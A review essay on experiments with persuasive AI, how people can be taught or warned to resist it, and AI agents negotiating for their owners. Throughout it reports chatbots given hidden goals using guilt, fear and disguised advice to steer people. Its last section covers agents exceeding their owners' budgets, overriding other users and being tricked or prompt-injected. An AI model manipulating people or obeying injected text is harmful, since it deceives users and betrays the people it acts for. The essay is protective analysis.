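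Participants could then stake a small bonus on their investment plan or keep it. In the same three groups, 62%, 60% and 52% staked some of it. The AI raised switching by nearly 30 percentage points but staking by only 8 to 10. The two measures aren't equivalent, because staking measured people's confidence in their plan rather than which fund they preferred. Elsewhere in the study, the AI did not reliably increase donations to political groups or spending on a trial of a food supplement.

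### Which parts of the conversation matter

In Akbulut and colleagues' political conversations, an AI told to use manipulative tactics was about as effective as one given only a hidden goal, even though 30% of its replies contained such a tactic, compared with 9% of the other's. The tactics did make a difference in the health conversations, where 55% of people switched supplements after talking to the AI told to use them and 41% after talking to the one with only a hidden goal. Among people who instead read a few reviews printed on cards, 46% switched, so the AI with only a hidden goal had no advantage over the cards.

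Emotional appeals had mixed results. Akbulut and colleagues found that people moved less in conversations where the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on other sources of information. The AI chose when to use each tactic, so it may have used guilt when someone was already resisting. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) reports that a chatbot with a pessimistic attitude seemed to draw more donations in charity appeals, but left people feeling worse and with a worse impression of it.

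Personalisation can draw on known facts about a person or on what they say in the conversation. In the 2025 political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models details such as a person's age, party and earlier opinions, which added less than half a point on average. In the bookshop, people were more likely to choose sponsored books when the chatbots used what they had just said they liked to explain why a sponsored book would suit them. What buyers volunteer about their needs may therefore be more useful to an AI seller than a file of facts about them. This is a problem for interest-based negotiation, which asks buyers to explain those needs. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that language models wrote better donation appeals than people did at every level of personalisation it compared, so personal details can't fully explain the models' advantage.

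Rapport seems to matter less than information, at least for political opinions. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down, people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, while their sense of being understood fell by 7. Human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. Still, in the 2025 experiments, talking with a model shifted opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message from the same model.

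Longer conversations do not explain the AI's advantage either. The slowed-down AI kept people talking for about as many turns as the fast one, but persuaded them less. People could leave after two turns, so this was mild persistence. None of these experiments tested an agent that sends a new offer every morning to someone who has already refused.

### Reasons for doubt, and some answers

Sceptics can point to a long record of disappointing results from older persuasion techniques. Reviews of many experiments found that asking for a small favour before a large one explains only about 2% or 3% of the variation in whether people comply. Gordon's 1996 review of 69 studies found that flattery made people like the flatterer, but that being liked did not reliably bring rewards. Feeley and colleagues concluded in 2012 that opening with an outrageous request gets more people to agree to a moderate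 one but does not reliably get more of them to follow through. If practised human manipulators achieve so little, claims that an AI can take control of an ordinary person's decisions need strong evidence.

The new experiments do not show how far a manipulative AI can move people outside a study. Most participants were paid to read what a chatbot wrote, for a median of 14 minutes in the debater experiments, whereas people elsewhere can close the window. The largest effects tended to come from decisions that cost participants nothing, such as dividing imaginary money or choosing a free book.

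The effects also fade. One month after the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the shift in opinion remained. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the people from their debater and canvasser experiments again after 5 to 10 months, and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the fundraising study, neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

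Firmly held views may be harder to move than the averages suggest. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) draws on transcripts from a 2024 experiment in which a chatbot argued with people about conspiracy theories they believed. Belief fell on average, but the people most invested in a theory often resisted, and some dismissed the chatbot as naive or gullible. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." People who simply disagree are easier to move. In the debater experiments, 48% of people who began by opposing the AI's position ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who faced human persuaders, depending on the group. But the debaters had picked issues on which they expected to be persuasive.

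Some of these objections matter less in bargaining. Persuasion that fades is a problem for a political campaign that needs votes in six months, but a seller only needs the buyer to agree once. If an AI talks a buyer into paying $65 for a bicycle he could have had for $55, he has lost $10 even if he regrets it by the evening. Small average effects can also be worth a lot to a company whose agent holds a million conversations.

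A bigger difficulty is that hardly any of these conversations were between open opponents. Sabour and colleagues' assistants and the bookshop chatbots all posed as advisers. A buyer knows that the seller's agent wants more of his money, and if he has checked the dealer's price, he has a firm limit on what he will pay. Someone choosing between unfamiliar books has no such limit. The results therefore apply most directly to an AI that seems to advise the buyer while serving the seller. The quiz is a partial exception, because people knew that their partner's advice might be bad and had money to lose. Claude still misled them more often than a person did.

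None of these experiments followed people through weeks of conversation with the same AI, as happens with companion apps and long-running scams. *The Bots of Persuasion* mentions reports of chatbots influencing people towards suicidal or homicidal thoughts. These cases suggest that some people are much more vulnerable than the average participant, but they don't show how many. Sabour and colleagues excluded people with mental health conditions to protect them, so their results provide little evidence about this group.

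A long relationship could make an AI more persuasive by building trust, or less persuasive by giving people time to catch its mistakes, as the quiz takers seem to have done. To avoid being caught, a scammer's AI could give good advice for weeks and lie only once, when it asks for money.

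## Can people be taught or warned to resist?

Short conversations with a persuasive AI can change people's opinions and some of their choices, so researchers have tried teaching people to resist and warning them about the AI. In two projects, telling people that a chatbot might be trying to persuade them roughly halved its effect on their political opinions. Lessons given beforehand have had smaller or less certain effects, and one made people trust AI less without reliably protecting them from a misleading article. None of these experiments involved a negotiation.

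### Inoculation

In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire proposed that inoculation could build people's resistance to persuasion, much as a vaccine builds resistance to disease. The first step, called threat, is to make people realise that someone may attack a belief they hold. They then meet a weakened version of the attack and read or work out a rebuttal.

Suppose a friend warns the bicycle buyer that the seller may try to rush him. She gives a weak example, "You'd better hurry, someone might want it one day," and they agree he will reply that he would like to inspect the bicycle first and can always go to the dealer. When the seller later says that a man with cash is already on his way, the buyer has had some practice at answering.

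McGuire's early experiments used beliefs that hardly anyone questions, such as the value of brushing one's teeth. People who have never had to defend a belief have no practice at it and little reason to think they need any. According to *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation* (Szabó, Yang and colleagues, 2026), his main result was that people who had met weakened arguments against their belief later resisted a strong attack better than people who had only read arguments in its favour.

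*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) cites a 2010 review of many experiments, in which Banas and Rains found that inoculation gives some protection even against arguments people have not met. This umbrella protection matters because an inventive seller can use arguments people have not rehearsed. The threat may prompt people to think of their own counterarguments, and practice may make this easier.

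Negotiation differs from McGuire's experiments because a buyer often has no belief to defend. The bicycle buyer doesn't know whether the frame has ever cracked, so his friend cannot give him a rebuttal to the claim that it hasn't. She can only prepare him for manipulation techniques such as false urgency. Many newer programmes, often called prebunking, teach people to recognise techniques for the same reason.

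### Learning that one has been fooled

In experiments published in 2002, Brad Sagarin, Robert Cialdini and colleagues taught students to distinguish advertisements that featured a real expert from those that presented someone without relevant expertise as an authority. After the lesson, students found the misleading advertisements less persuasive and the honest ones more persuasive. However, people may ignore such lessons because they think only others fall for tricks.

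In another experiment, the lesson worked best when students first judged a misleading advertisement and then learned that it had fooled them. Just telling them they were vulnerable was less effective. A negotiation teacher could copy this by having a practice seller lie about the frame, complete the sale, and then show the learner the crack.

### Preparing for a misleading text

Szabó and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could inoculate people against persuasion. They had 61 people complete four lessons, three on health and one on protecting nature. In each lesson, participants rated on a 15-point scale how certain they were of a true claim, and later read a persuasive essay against it. Their preparation for the essay was different in each lesson: they read an essay that supported the claim, wrote rebuttals of four misconceptions, debated a chatbot that at first argued for the misconceptions,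 or had no preparation.

With outliers removed, the misleading essay reduced people's certainty by 2.2 points when they had not prepared, 1.8 after reading, 1.6 after writing and 0.5 after debating the chatbot. In a direct comparison, debating the chatbot worked clearly better than no preparation. But the four conditions did not differ significantly in an overall test, and in an analysis that allowed for differences between people and topics, the chatbot's advantage over no preparation was only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. The trial provides only weak evidence that debating a chatbot helps. It may also have underestimated the benefit of inoculation, because people read the misleading essay straight after preparing, and resistance is usually stronger after a delay.

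In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) report a much larger trial from around the 2024 American presidential election. They prepared some registered voters for rumours about either voting by non-citizens or dead and impossibly old people on the voter rolls. GPT-4o supplied the rebuttals, in a chatbot conversation for about nine in ten voters and in an article for the rest. A control group got AI-written material on other subjects, such as making a plan to vote. All 5,432 voters then read two published articles that made the false claims.

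Prepared voters agreed with the rumours 0.32 points less than the control group on a scale from 0 to 10. When 4,385 of the voters answered again one to three weeks later, the difference was 0.20 points. The effect seems to have shrunk, although chance could explain some of the drop. The article worked about as well as the chatbot, but too few people read it to rule out a small difference.

Preparation also lowered belief in the other set of rumours, which the voters' lesson had not covered, by 0.48 points at first and 0.44 later. This resembles umbrella protection. However, voters read misleading articles only about the rumours they had prepared for, so the result does not show that they could resist such articles about the other rumours.

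Both trials used chatbots as teachers and a fixed text as the attack. A seller's agent, by contrast, can drop an argument that the buyer rebuts and try another.

### General distrust and discrimination

Another approach is to discredit the source. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,223 Americans. Some participants first read that AI models reflect human biases and sometimes make things up. They then read an article by ChatGPT with misleading arguments for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone.

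The lesson lowered people's general trust in AI-generated information in both experiments, but did not reliably reduce the article's influence on their answers about the economy. In the second experiment, it reduced that influence by about 0.25 standard deviations, compared with an average effect of 0.43 in Banas and Rains's review. This reduction was too small to distinguish from no effect. ChatGPT's disclaimer that it can make mistakes also had no detectable effect.

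Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers did not know enough about economics to find the article's flaws. A correction after the article did reduce its influence. The correction said that the article's evidence was largely wrong and listed common criticisms of the theory. When people got both the lesson and the correction, the article had no detectable influence. Similarly, telling a bicycle buyer that sellers lie does not help him work out which of the seller's statements is false, but a mechanic might help him do so.

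General distrust can also cost a buyer good deals. Suppose he gains $15 by buying from an honest seller and loses $25 by buying from a dishonest one, and one seller in five is dishonest. If he buys from everyone, his average gain is:

0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 25 = $7

If a course makes him walk away from half of all sellers, honest or not, his average gain falls to $3.50. If it makes him walk away from half of the dishonest sellers and none of the honest ones, his gain rises to $9.50. Distrusting all sellers equally helps him only when more than 37.5% of them are dishonest, because buying from everyone then loses money on average.

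One lesson did change how people responded to a live AI, but it may have worked indiscriminately. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), people spent about 15 minutes playing LLMimic, a game in which they took the role of a language model in training. They predicted the next word, imitated example answers, and chose the responses that would earn a higher reward. The game included examples of persuasion and manipulation. A control group watched a video on the history of AI.

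The 274 participants then talked with a GPT-4o agent that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money from them for no particular cause, or recommended hotels and featured some of them. LLMimic reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%, although the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 66%. In the control group, 32% of those asked for money without a cause agreed to pay. A 42% reduction in the odds would lower that to about 22%. Participants knew that no money would change hands.

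The game seemed to weaken both the charity's appeal and the dubious request. Among people who agreed to pay, players gave more to the charity and less to the dubious agent than the control group did, but this comparison excludes people who refused. Players also rated their AI literacy higher, but those ratings did not explain why they were harder to persuade, so it is unclear which part of the game worked.

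### Warnings in a live conversation

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed politics with GPT-4.1 or Grok 4.5, which had instructions to change their views. Some participants first read a warning of a few sentences, which explained that AI models can have motives beyond accuracy, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue.

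The warnings reduced the change in people's views by about 48%, or two points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the AI would argue for made no detectable difference. The warnings also did not reliably reduce trust in AI in general, which is nearly the opposite of what Spearing and colleagues found. Orchinik and Rand's participants may have been better able to use their suspicion because most people already know some arguments about politics, while few know much about trickle-down economics.

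Telling people only that they are talking to an AI does not seem to help. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 with no label and 13.1 with a prominent "AI-generated" label. When the label also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its goal, the shift was only 6.3 points.

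The plain label probably failed because people already knew what it told them. In every group, including those who saw no label, at least 98% knew that they had talked with an AI. Those who saw the instructions argued back more, but were not noticeably angrier. Since August 2026, European Union law has required chatbot providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, but these results suggest that people need to know what the AI is trying to do.

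*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested more detailed warnings with 488 people who asked an AI for advice. The AI had a hidden, harmful goal, such as steering someone asking about managing money towards risky decisions. After its third reply, some participants saw a notice that the AI could be manipulative, and tags under the replies that used a manipulative tactic. They could click on a reply to see the manipulative phrase, the name of the tactic and the motive behind it. People without this help moved 15.3 points towards the AI's goal on a 100-point scale, while people with it moved 3.3.

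This is close to a best case, because the tags came from the AI's own plan for each reply, which an ordinary user's software could not access. When the researchers used a separate language model to label tactics from the text alone, its labels hardly matched those of two human readers, who agreed only moderately with each other.

Warnings helped much less in the online bookshop described earlier, where most people chose a sponsored book despite a warning and labels. People may find it easier to argue with a political claim than with a plain description of a book they have never heard of. Bargaining can involve both kinds of statement, since a buyer can dispute a price but may know nothing about the battery.

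It is also unclear how long these effects last. Researchers measured them straight after a single conversation, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that people may stop responding to a notice they see every day.

### Recognising a tactic and resisting it

Many prebunking trials test whether people can name a manipulative tactic. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* describes a 19-second Instagram video about fearmongering, advertised to 375,597 young adults in the United Kingdom. In a later poll, 60% of respondents who had watched at least half of the video correctly identified emotional manipulation in a made-up headline, compared with 38% of a control group. The gap was about the same five months later, though the respondents were probably different people.

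This suggests that recognition can last, though the researchers could not assign people to the groups fully at random. They did not ask poll respondents whether they believed the headline. They also used only one headline, so the results don't rule out that viewers became equally suspicious of honest ones.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) measured recognition of manipulation and resistance to it separately. In the study, 150 people planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a GPT-4o chatbot. At ten fixed points, the chatbot tried to steer them by flattering them, favouring a brand, claiming human experiences, bringing up a topic they had not raised, or giving harmful advice. A separate AI model monitored the conversation and, for some groups, made a cartoon dog bark when it detected one of these tactics. Participants could also flag suspicious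 messages themselves.

| Help given | Suggestions followed | Manipulative messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Alert that people could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Alert that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissible alert reliably reduced how often people followed the chatbot's suggestions. In one choice, the chatbot favoured a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. Half of the people without help chose it, compared with 13% of those who got this alert. The briefings might have helped too, since an experiment with 30 people in each group could easily have missed a moderate effect.

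People who got the alert flagged hardly more messages than people with no help. They may have seen no reason to flag a message the alert had already responded to, but they also reported no greater awareness of manipulation afterwards. People can apparently resist a suggestion without consciously identifying a tactic. Conversely, in an experiment cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, people who realised that an assistant was steering their shopping still often chose the product it promoted.

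The conversations in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* suggest how people respond once they have been warned. They went along with the AI in about 40% of their messages, disputed its claims in 28%, and questioned its motives in fewer than 5%. The more often people went along, the further they tended to shift towards the AI's goal, while those who disputed its claims more often shifted slightly less. Questioning its motives had no clear link with the direction of the shift. These are only correlations, but they fit the earlier advice to ask a seller specific questions. Fisher and Ury's advice to name a tactic may be less effective against an AI, which can deny the tactic and continue.

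### Pauses and second opinions

Poonsiriwong and colleagues required people to type a reply before they could continue, which created a kind of pause but did not reliably help. However, people could type anything, and the conversation with the chatbot resumed as soon as they finished. A buyer who leaves until the next morning has much more time to check the seller's claims, but none of these trials tested a break of that kind.

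Second opinions have somewhat better support, provided the advisers disagree. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar area of science or technology. Participants chose again after reading a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement. The share who chose correctly rose from 41% to 58%. When a single AI argued for one statement, which could be the false one, accuracy did not improve (51% before and 49% after).

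A debate may help because each side has a reason to point out the other's mistakes, but more than 40% of people were still wrong after reading one. A weighted vote combining several people's answers did better, with 65% accuracy. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 became more accurate after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to become less accurate.

If the bicycle buyer wants a second opinion from an AI, he should probably ask it for the best case against buying, not just whether $60 is a good price. It could point out that the seller never answered his question about the frame, though it couldn't tell him whether the frame is cracked.

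### From persuasion to bargaining

The trials of LLMimic, the political warnings, the quoted instructions, DISARM and AI Watchdog used a live AI that could adapt its replies, although AI Watchdog's chatbot tried its tactics at fixed points. The other trials used prepared texts, headlines or debates. The trials in which agents recommended hotels or asked for money came closest to bargaining, but participants didn't exchange offers with the agents.

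Warnings seem to work by telling people about a motive they had not considered. They may help less in an open negotiation, because a buyer already knows that the seller's agent wants a high price. Telling him so may add as little as telling people that a chatbot is an AI. He would learn more from a warning that the agent may invent rival offers, or that an assistant offering seemingly neutral advice works for the shop.

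A warning could also make a buyer too guarded to find good trades. The persuasion trials could not measure this harm, because people lost nothing by ignoring the AI.

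## What happens when an AI agent negotiates for you?

A bicycle buyer who hates haggling could leave it to an AI agent. The seller then couldn't make him feel guilty about her ruined Saturday or rush him with a ten-minute deadline, though she might still be able to trick his agent. Agents have already bought and sold real goods this way, and their owners were broadly satisfied. But agents running on a weaker model got worse prices, and their owners apparently didn't notice.

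### Anthropic's office market

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic had agents trade its employees' belongings. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees in San Francisco each received a budget of $100. Claude, the company's language model, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each employee's answers became their agent's prompt. The agents then advertised items, haggled and closed deals on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The employees could not intervene, and the agents did not need their approval to close a deal.

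Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once but carried out the deals from only one, and participants didn't know which until the end. In that market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the owners then met to exchange the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. Every agent in that market and one other ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model at the time. In the remaining two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead, so the evidence about weaker agents comes from deals that were never carried out.

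To compare the models, Anthropic estimated how the price of the same item changed with the agents on each side:

price = item's usual level + adjustment for the market + 2.68S − 2.45B

Sellers whose agents ran on Opus got $2.68 more for an item, on average, than sellers whose agents ran on Haiku, and buyers with Opus agents paid $2.45 less than buyers with Haiku agents. The average price was about $20, so these differences are large enough to matter. Opus agents also completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents did.

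Some gaps were much larger. Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, while Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. Haiku asked $40 for a lab-grown ruby and came down to $35. Opus asked $60, and competing buyers bid the price up to $65.

The agents chose which deals to pursue, so part of the advantage may have come from finding good deals rather than haggling. The goods also differed from one deal to the next. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. In the equation, the buyer's model accounts for only $2.45 of that $5.55 gap, so the rest probably reflects differences in the goods.

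### Worse deals that seemed fair

After the trading, participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 was fairest and either end meant the deal was unfair to one side. The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. People with Opus agents were slightly more satisfied with their deals, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Averaging the fairness ratings may hide some bad deals. If one end of the scale meant the deal favored the seller and the other meant it favored the buyer, a weak agent that sold too low and bought too high could still have an average rating near the middle.

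Anthropic also asked people to rank their results from each market. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. At least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for chance to be an unlikely explanation, so this group was too small to reveal a moderate preference. People may also care more about getting a book they want than about saving $2 on it.

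Still, the participants saw the results of all four markets before they ranked them, while an ordinary owner sees the results of only one. Someone whose agent sells a bike for $38 has no easy way to find out that another agent would have got $65.

### Telling an agent to bargain hard

In the interviews, some people asked for a friendly agent and others for a tough one. One wanted his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude read the transcripts and identify who had asked for aggressive bargaining, then checked whether this affected sales and prices.

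Anthropic found that aggressive bargaining had no reliable effect on price. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for the items they sold, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Allowing for this reduced the difference to about $1, which could be chance. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than others on average, which could also be chance.

A small effect can easily go undetected in a market with 69 people. Even in the far larger MIT tournament, an agent's style explained very little of the variation in its gains. Anthropic also mentions a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that the way people prompt their agents does affect how well the agents do. The agents in Project Deal did follow some instructions. One employee asked his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it did so in every negotiation that Anthropic quotes.

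How hard an agent should push is a separate question. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Anthropic is consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the other side.

### What the agent doesn't know about its owner

Anthropic's next market, described in *Project Swap* (2026), was for books. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and had an agent trade on their behalf. They also ranked ten books so that the researchers could compare each person's ranking with the agent's.

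The agent and its owner agreed on 61% of pairs of books. With ten books, a typical agent got about 27 of the 45 possible pairs right, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good after such a short chat, but an agent choosing between two books would still often pick the wrong one.

The researchers then reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected the results more than the instructions did. But the markets fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about their owners. Bad trading contributed much less.

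The bicycle sale shows how this can happen without any trickery. Suppose the buyer tells his agent to get a bicycle for no more than $70, but forgets to mention that he starts a new job on Monday and has no car. The seller offers the bicycle for $55 if he collects it, or $65 if she delivers it. The agent follows his instructions and picks the $55 offer, which leaves the buyer $15 better off than buying from the dealer. But delivery is worth $20 to him, so the $65 offer would have left him $25 better off, which is $10 more.

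If he had been haggling himself, he might have thought of delivery as soon as she mentioned her van. Interest-based negotiation depends on such moments, because people don't always know what matters to them until someone raises it. An agent can ask the seller about her interests as well as a person can, but it knows only the interests its owner discussed with it beforehand. In Project Deal, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had.

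### Unequal agents and broken budgets

Everyone in Project Deal worked for the same company, and most owners had little reason to exploit each other. A shop's agent may be less cooperative and may run on a much better model than the customer's phone can run. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested such mismatches by having nine models haggle over electronics, vehicles and property. Both agents received the retail price, but only the seller's agent received the wholesale price, which GPT-4o had estimated.

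The table compares deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, with deals in which one side had a weaker model. It covers the 39 negotiations in which every pairing reached a deal.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount | Average price compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | (baseline) |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2.1% higher |
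| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1.1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 6.9% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14.1% lower |

Sellers lost more than buyers did by using a weak agent. The last column understates sellers' losses because it shows price, not profit. If a shop buys something for $80 and normally sells it for $94, a 14% lower price cuts its profit from $14 to less than $1. In Project Deal, the weaker model cost buyers and sellers about the same, so the larger loss for sellers may depend on the models or the goods.

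Some agents also exceeded their owners' budgets. Zhu and colleagues gave buyers five budgets, ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale price. At the lowest budget, no price was acceptable to both sides, so the agents should have walked away. Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest model in the main experiment, went over budget in 11.8% of cases overall, GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, and the other models in fewer than 5%. Agents overspent only when the budget was below the retail price.

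When owners set large budgets, some agents paid more than the retail price, often after the seller had asked about their budget and they had revealed it. DeepSeek's models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini never overpaid. But buyers in general got smaller discounts when they had larger budgets, with a gap of nearly 9 percentage points between the largest and smallest budgets. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because an agent with a very small budget can only make a deal at a large discount. But Zhu and colleagues also saw agents accept the first price within a generous budget, even though they had been told to get the lowest price possible.

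A buyer should therefore tell his agent his reservation value, not how much money he has. If he has $200 in the bank and the dealer charges $70, an agent told only about the $200 might treat $90 as a good price.

These models are now old, and newer ones probably overspend less. But an owner can't assume a small, cheap model would pass the walk-away test that *PieArena* gave most of its models.

### Adviser, coach or delegate

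A buyer can also use an AI without handing over the negotiation. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of AI help in the chip-trading game that Qian and colleagues had used to compare people with AI agents. An adviser suggested a move, which the player could change or ignore. A coach commented on the move the player was planning. A delegate made the move for the player, who could not veto it. All three ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

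The 243 participants played in groups of three, and each group played one game with each kind of help. In each game, all three players had access to the same kind and could decide on every turn whether to use it. The last column of the table shows the change in the group's joint gain, as a share of the highest gain possible. Groups without AI achieved 53.7% of the highest possible gain in the earlier experiment.

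| Kind of help | Would choose it for another game | Used it for at least one offer | Change in joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | 72% | +0.6 points |
| Coach | 15% | 62% | +2.6 points |
| Delegate | 19% | 65% | +8.4 points |

People liked the adviser best but seem to have done better with the delegate. The evidence for the delegate's advantage is fairly weak, because its effect was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.10) once the researchers corrected for testing three kinds of help. The estimated effect also looks too high. It implies that groups with access to a delegate achieved about 62%, but groups of only AI agents achieved just 59.5% in simulations, and about a third of the people with a delegate never let it make an offer.

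Zhu, Thain and colleagues blame what they call a human filter. They think the AI made better proposals than people did, but players with an adviser often changed or ignored them and went back to cautious, evenly balanced swaps. In the games with an adviser, accepted offers created an average joint gain of $3.20 when the player had used the AI and $2.68 when they had not.

Their figures fit this explanation only in part. Almost as many AI-assisted offers succeeded in the adviser games (158) as in the delegate games (160), and they were nearly as good. The bigger difference was in the offers people made on their own, which created $2.68 in the adviser games and $3.11 in the delegate games. The researchers think the delegates' offers improved the later trades available to everyone. Another possibility is that people delegated the hard turns and kept the easy ones. People using the adviser also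 had less time, because waiting for the AI took about ten seconds of each 60-second turn.

One participant liked the adviser because "I still have full control", but that control had little chance to be useful in this game because players could not put emotional pressure on one another's agents or invent rival offers. The experiment therefore measured what people lose by overruling good advice, but not what they might save by stopping an agent that someone has fooled.

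### Do agents resist manipulation better than people?

An AI agent can repeat a question ten times, when a tired or embarrassed person might stop asking. It also has no personal plans that a false deadline could disrupt. But these advantages may not make it immune to emotional pressure.

In the *EvoEmo* experiments, AI agents acting as sellers gave discounts to angry and tearful buyers. An agent can apparently make the concession a person would make out of guilt, whether or not it feels anything. It learned from human conversations, in which people often give in when they hear a sad story.

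Project Deal contains a milder example. The cowboy's agent wanted a folding bike with an asking price of $75. It called itself "a humble cowpoke tryin' to make it in this world" and offered $55. The seller's agent agreed to $65, halfway between the offer and the asking price, so the plea may have made no difference. The buyer's agent had also said at the start that it could spend up to $100, which a careful human buyer would have kept quiet.

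People who set out to fool an agent can do much more damage. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes how journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* talked an AI agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. Anthropic had run a similar business in its own office in 2025 and describes it as a physical version of Vending-Bench, the simulated vending machine test. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, wondered whether the company's staff could be trusted not to trick the agent, and concluded, "Evidently not!" Anthropic said it would not hire the agent to run such a business.

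These customers were partly playing, and a human shopkeeper would have known it. They could also keep trying. Suppose a trick has only a 2% chance of working each time, and the agent starts every conversation without any memory of the last. The chance that at least one of 50 attempts works is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

A human seller would become suspicious long before the fiftieth attempt. Older language models also tended to give in to persistence. Newer models may be harder to wear down, as GPT-5's results against business students suggest, but those students were bargaining for a grade and not trying to break the agent.

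None of these studies tested people and agents against the same manipulative counterpart, so they can't show which resist manipulation better overall. They do suggest that people and agents fail in different ways. A person is unlikely to give away a PlayStation because of a stranger's clever story, but may well pay $10 too much to end an awkward conversation.

### When agents shop among agents

A main attraction of using an agent is that it can question many sellers at once. A person would have to phone several restaurants to find one with free parking and a particular dish, while an agent can message them all with almost no extra effort. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated market built at Microsoft. Customers' agents searched for businesses, such as Mexican restaurants and building contractors, and exchanged messages with the businesses' agents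 before deciding whether to accept a proposal and pay.

The best models got close to the ideal result for customers, but only when the search returned the right businesses. They did much worse as the market grew. Every model also strongly favoured the first proposal it received, so answering quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times larger than offering better quality did.

A seller dealing with these agents would only need to answer first to stop the buyer from shopping around, whereas with a human buyer she has to invent a deadline. If the buyer's agent writes to five bicycle sellers and accepts $65 from the fastest, it may never consider the one who replies a minute later and asks for $55. The buyer would see that his agent had contacted five sellers and might assume that it had compared their offers. Businesses would have more reason to speed up their replies than to improve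 what they sell.

Bansal and colleagues also found that models were vulnerable to manipulation by the businesses' agents. Some of this manipulation resembles what works on people, but prompt injection has no close human equivalent. An agent receives both its owner's instructions and the seller's messages as text, so it can mistake part of a message or product listing for a new instruction, as some agents in the MIT tournament did. Anthropic thinks prompt injection could become a new security problem for online trade. Project Deal wasn't designed to be adversarial, so its owners' satisfaction is little evidence that agents are safe from such attacks.

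This leaves the owner with a version of the negotiator's dilemma. Project Swap suggests he should tell his agent more, because it can't look for trades it doesn't know he wants. But anything he tells it may end up in a message to the seller. If the agent knows that he starts work on Monday, it can ask for delivery. If it also reveals that he has no other way to get to work, the seller can charge him more.

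Agents can also serve their owners badly when nobody is trying to trick them. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested groups of simulated users who had to share a resource, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people, and some groups stalled as they grew.

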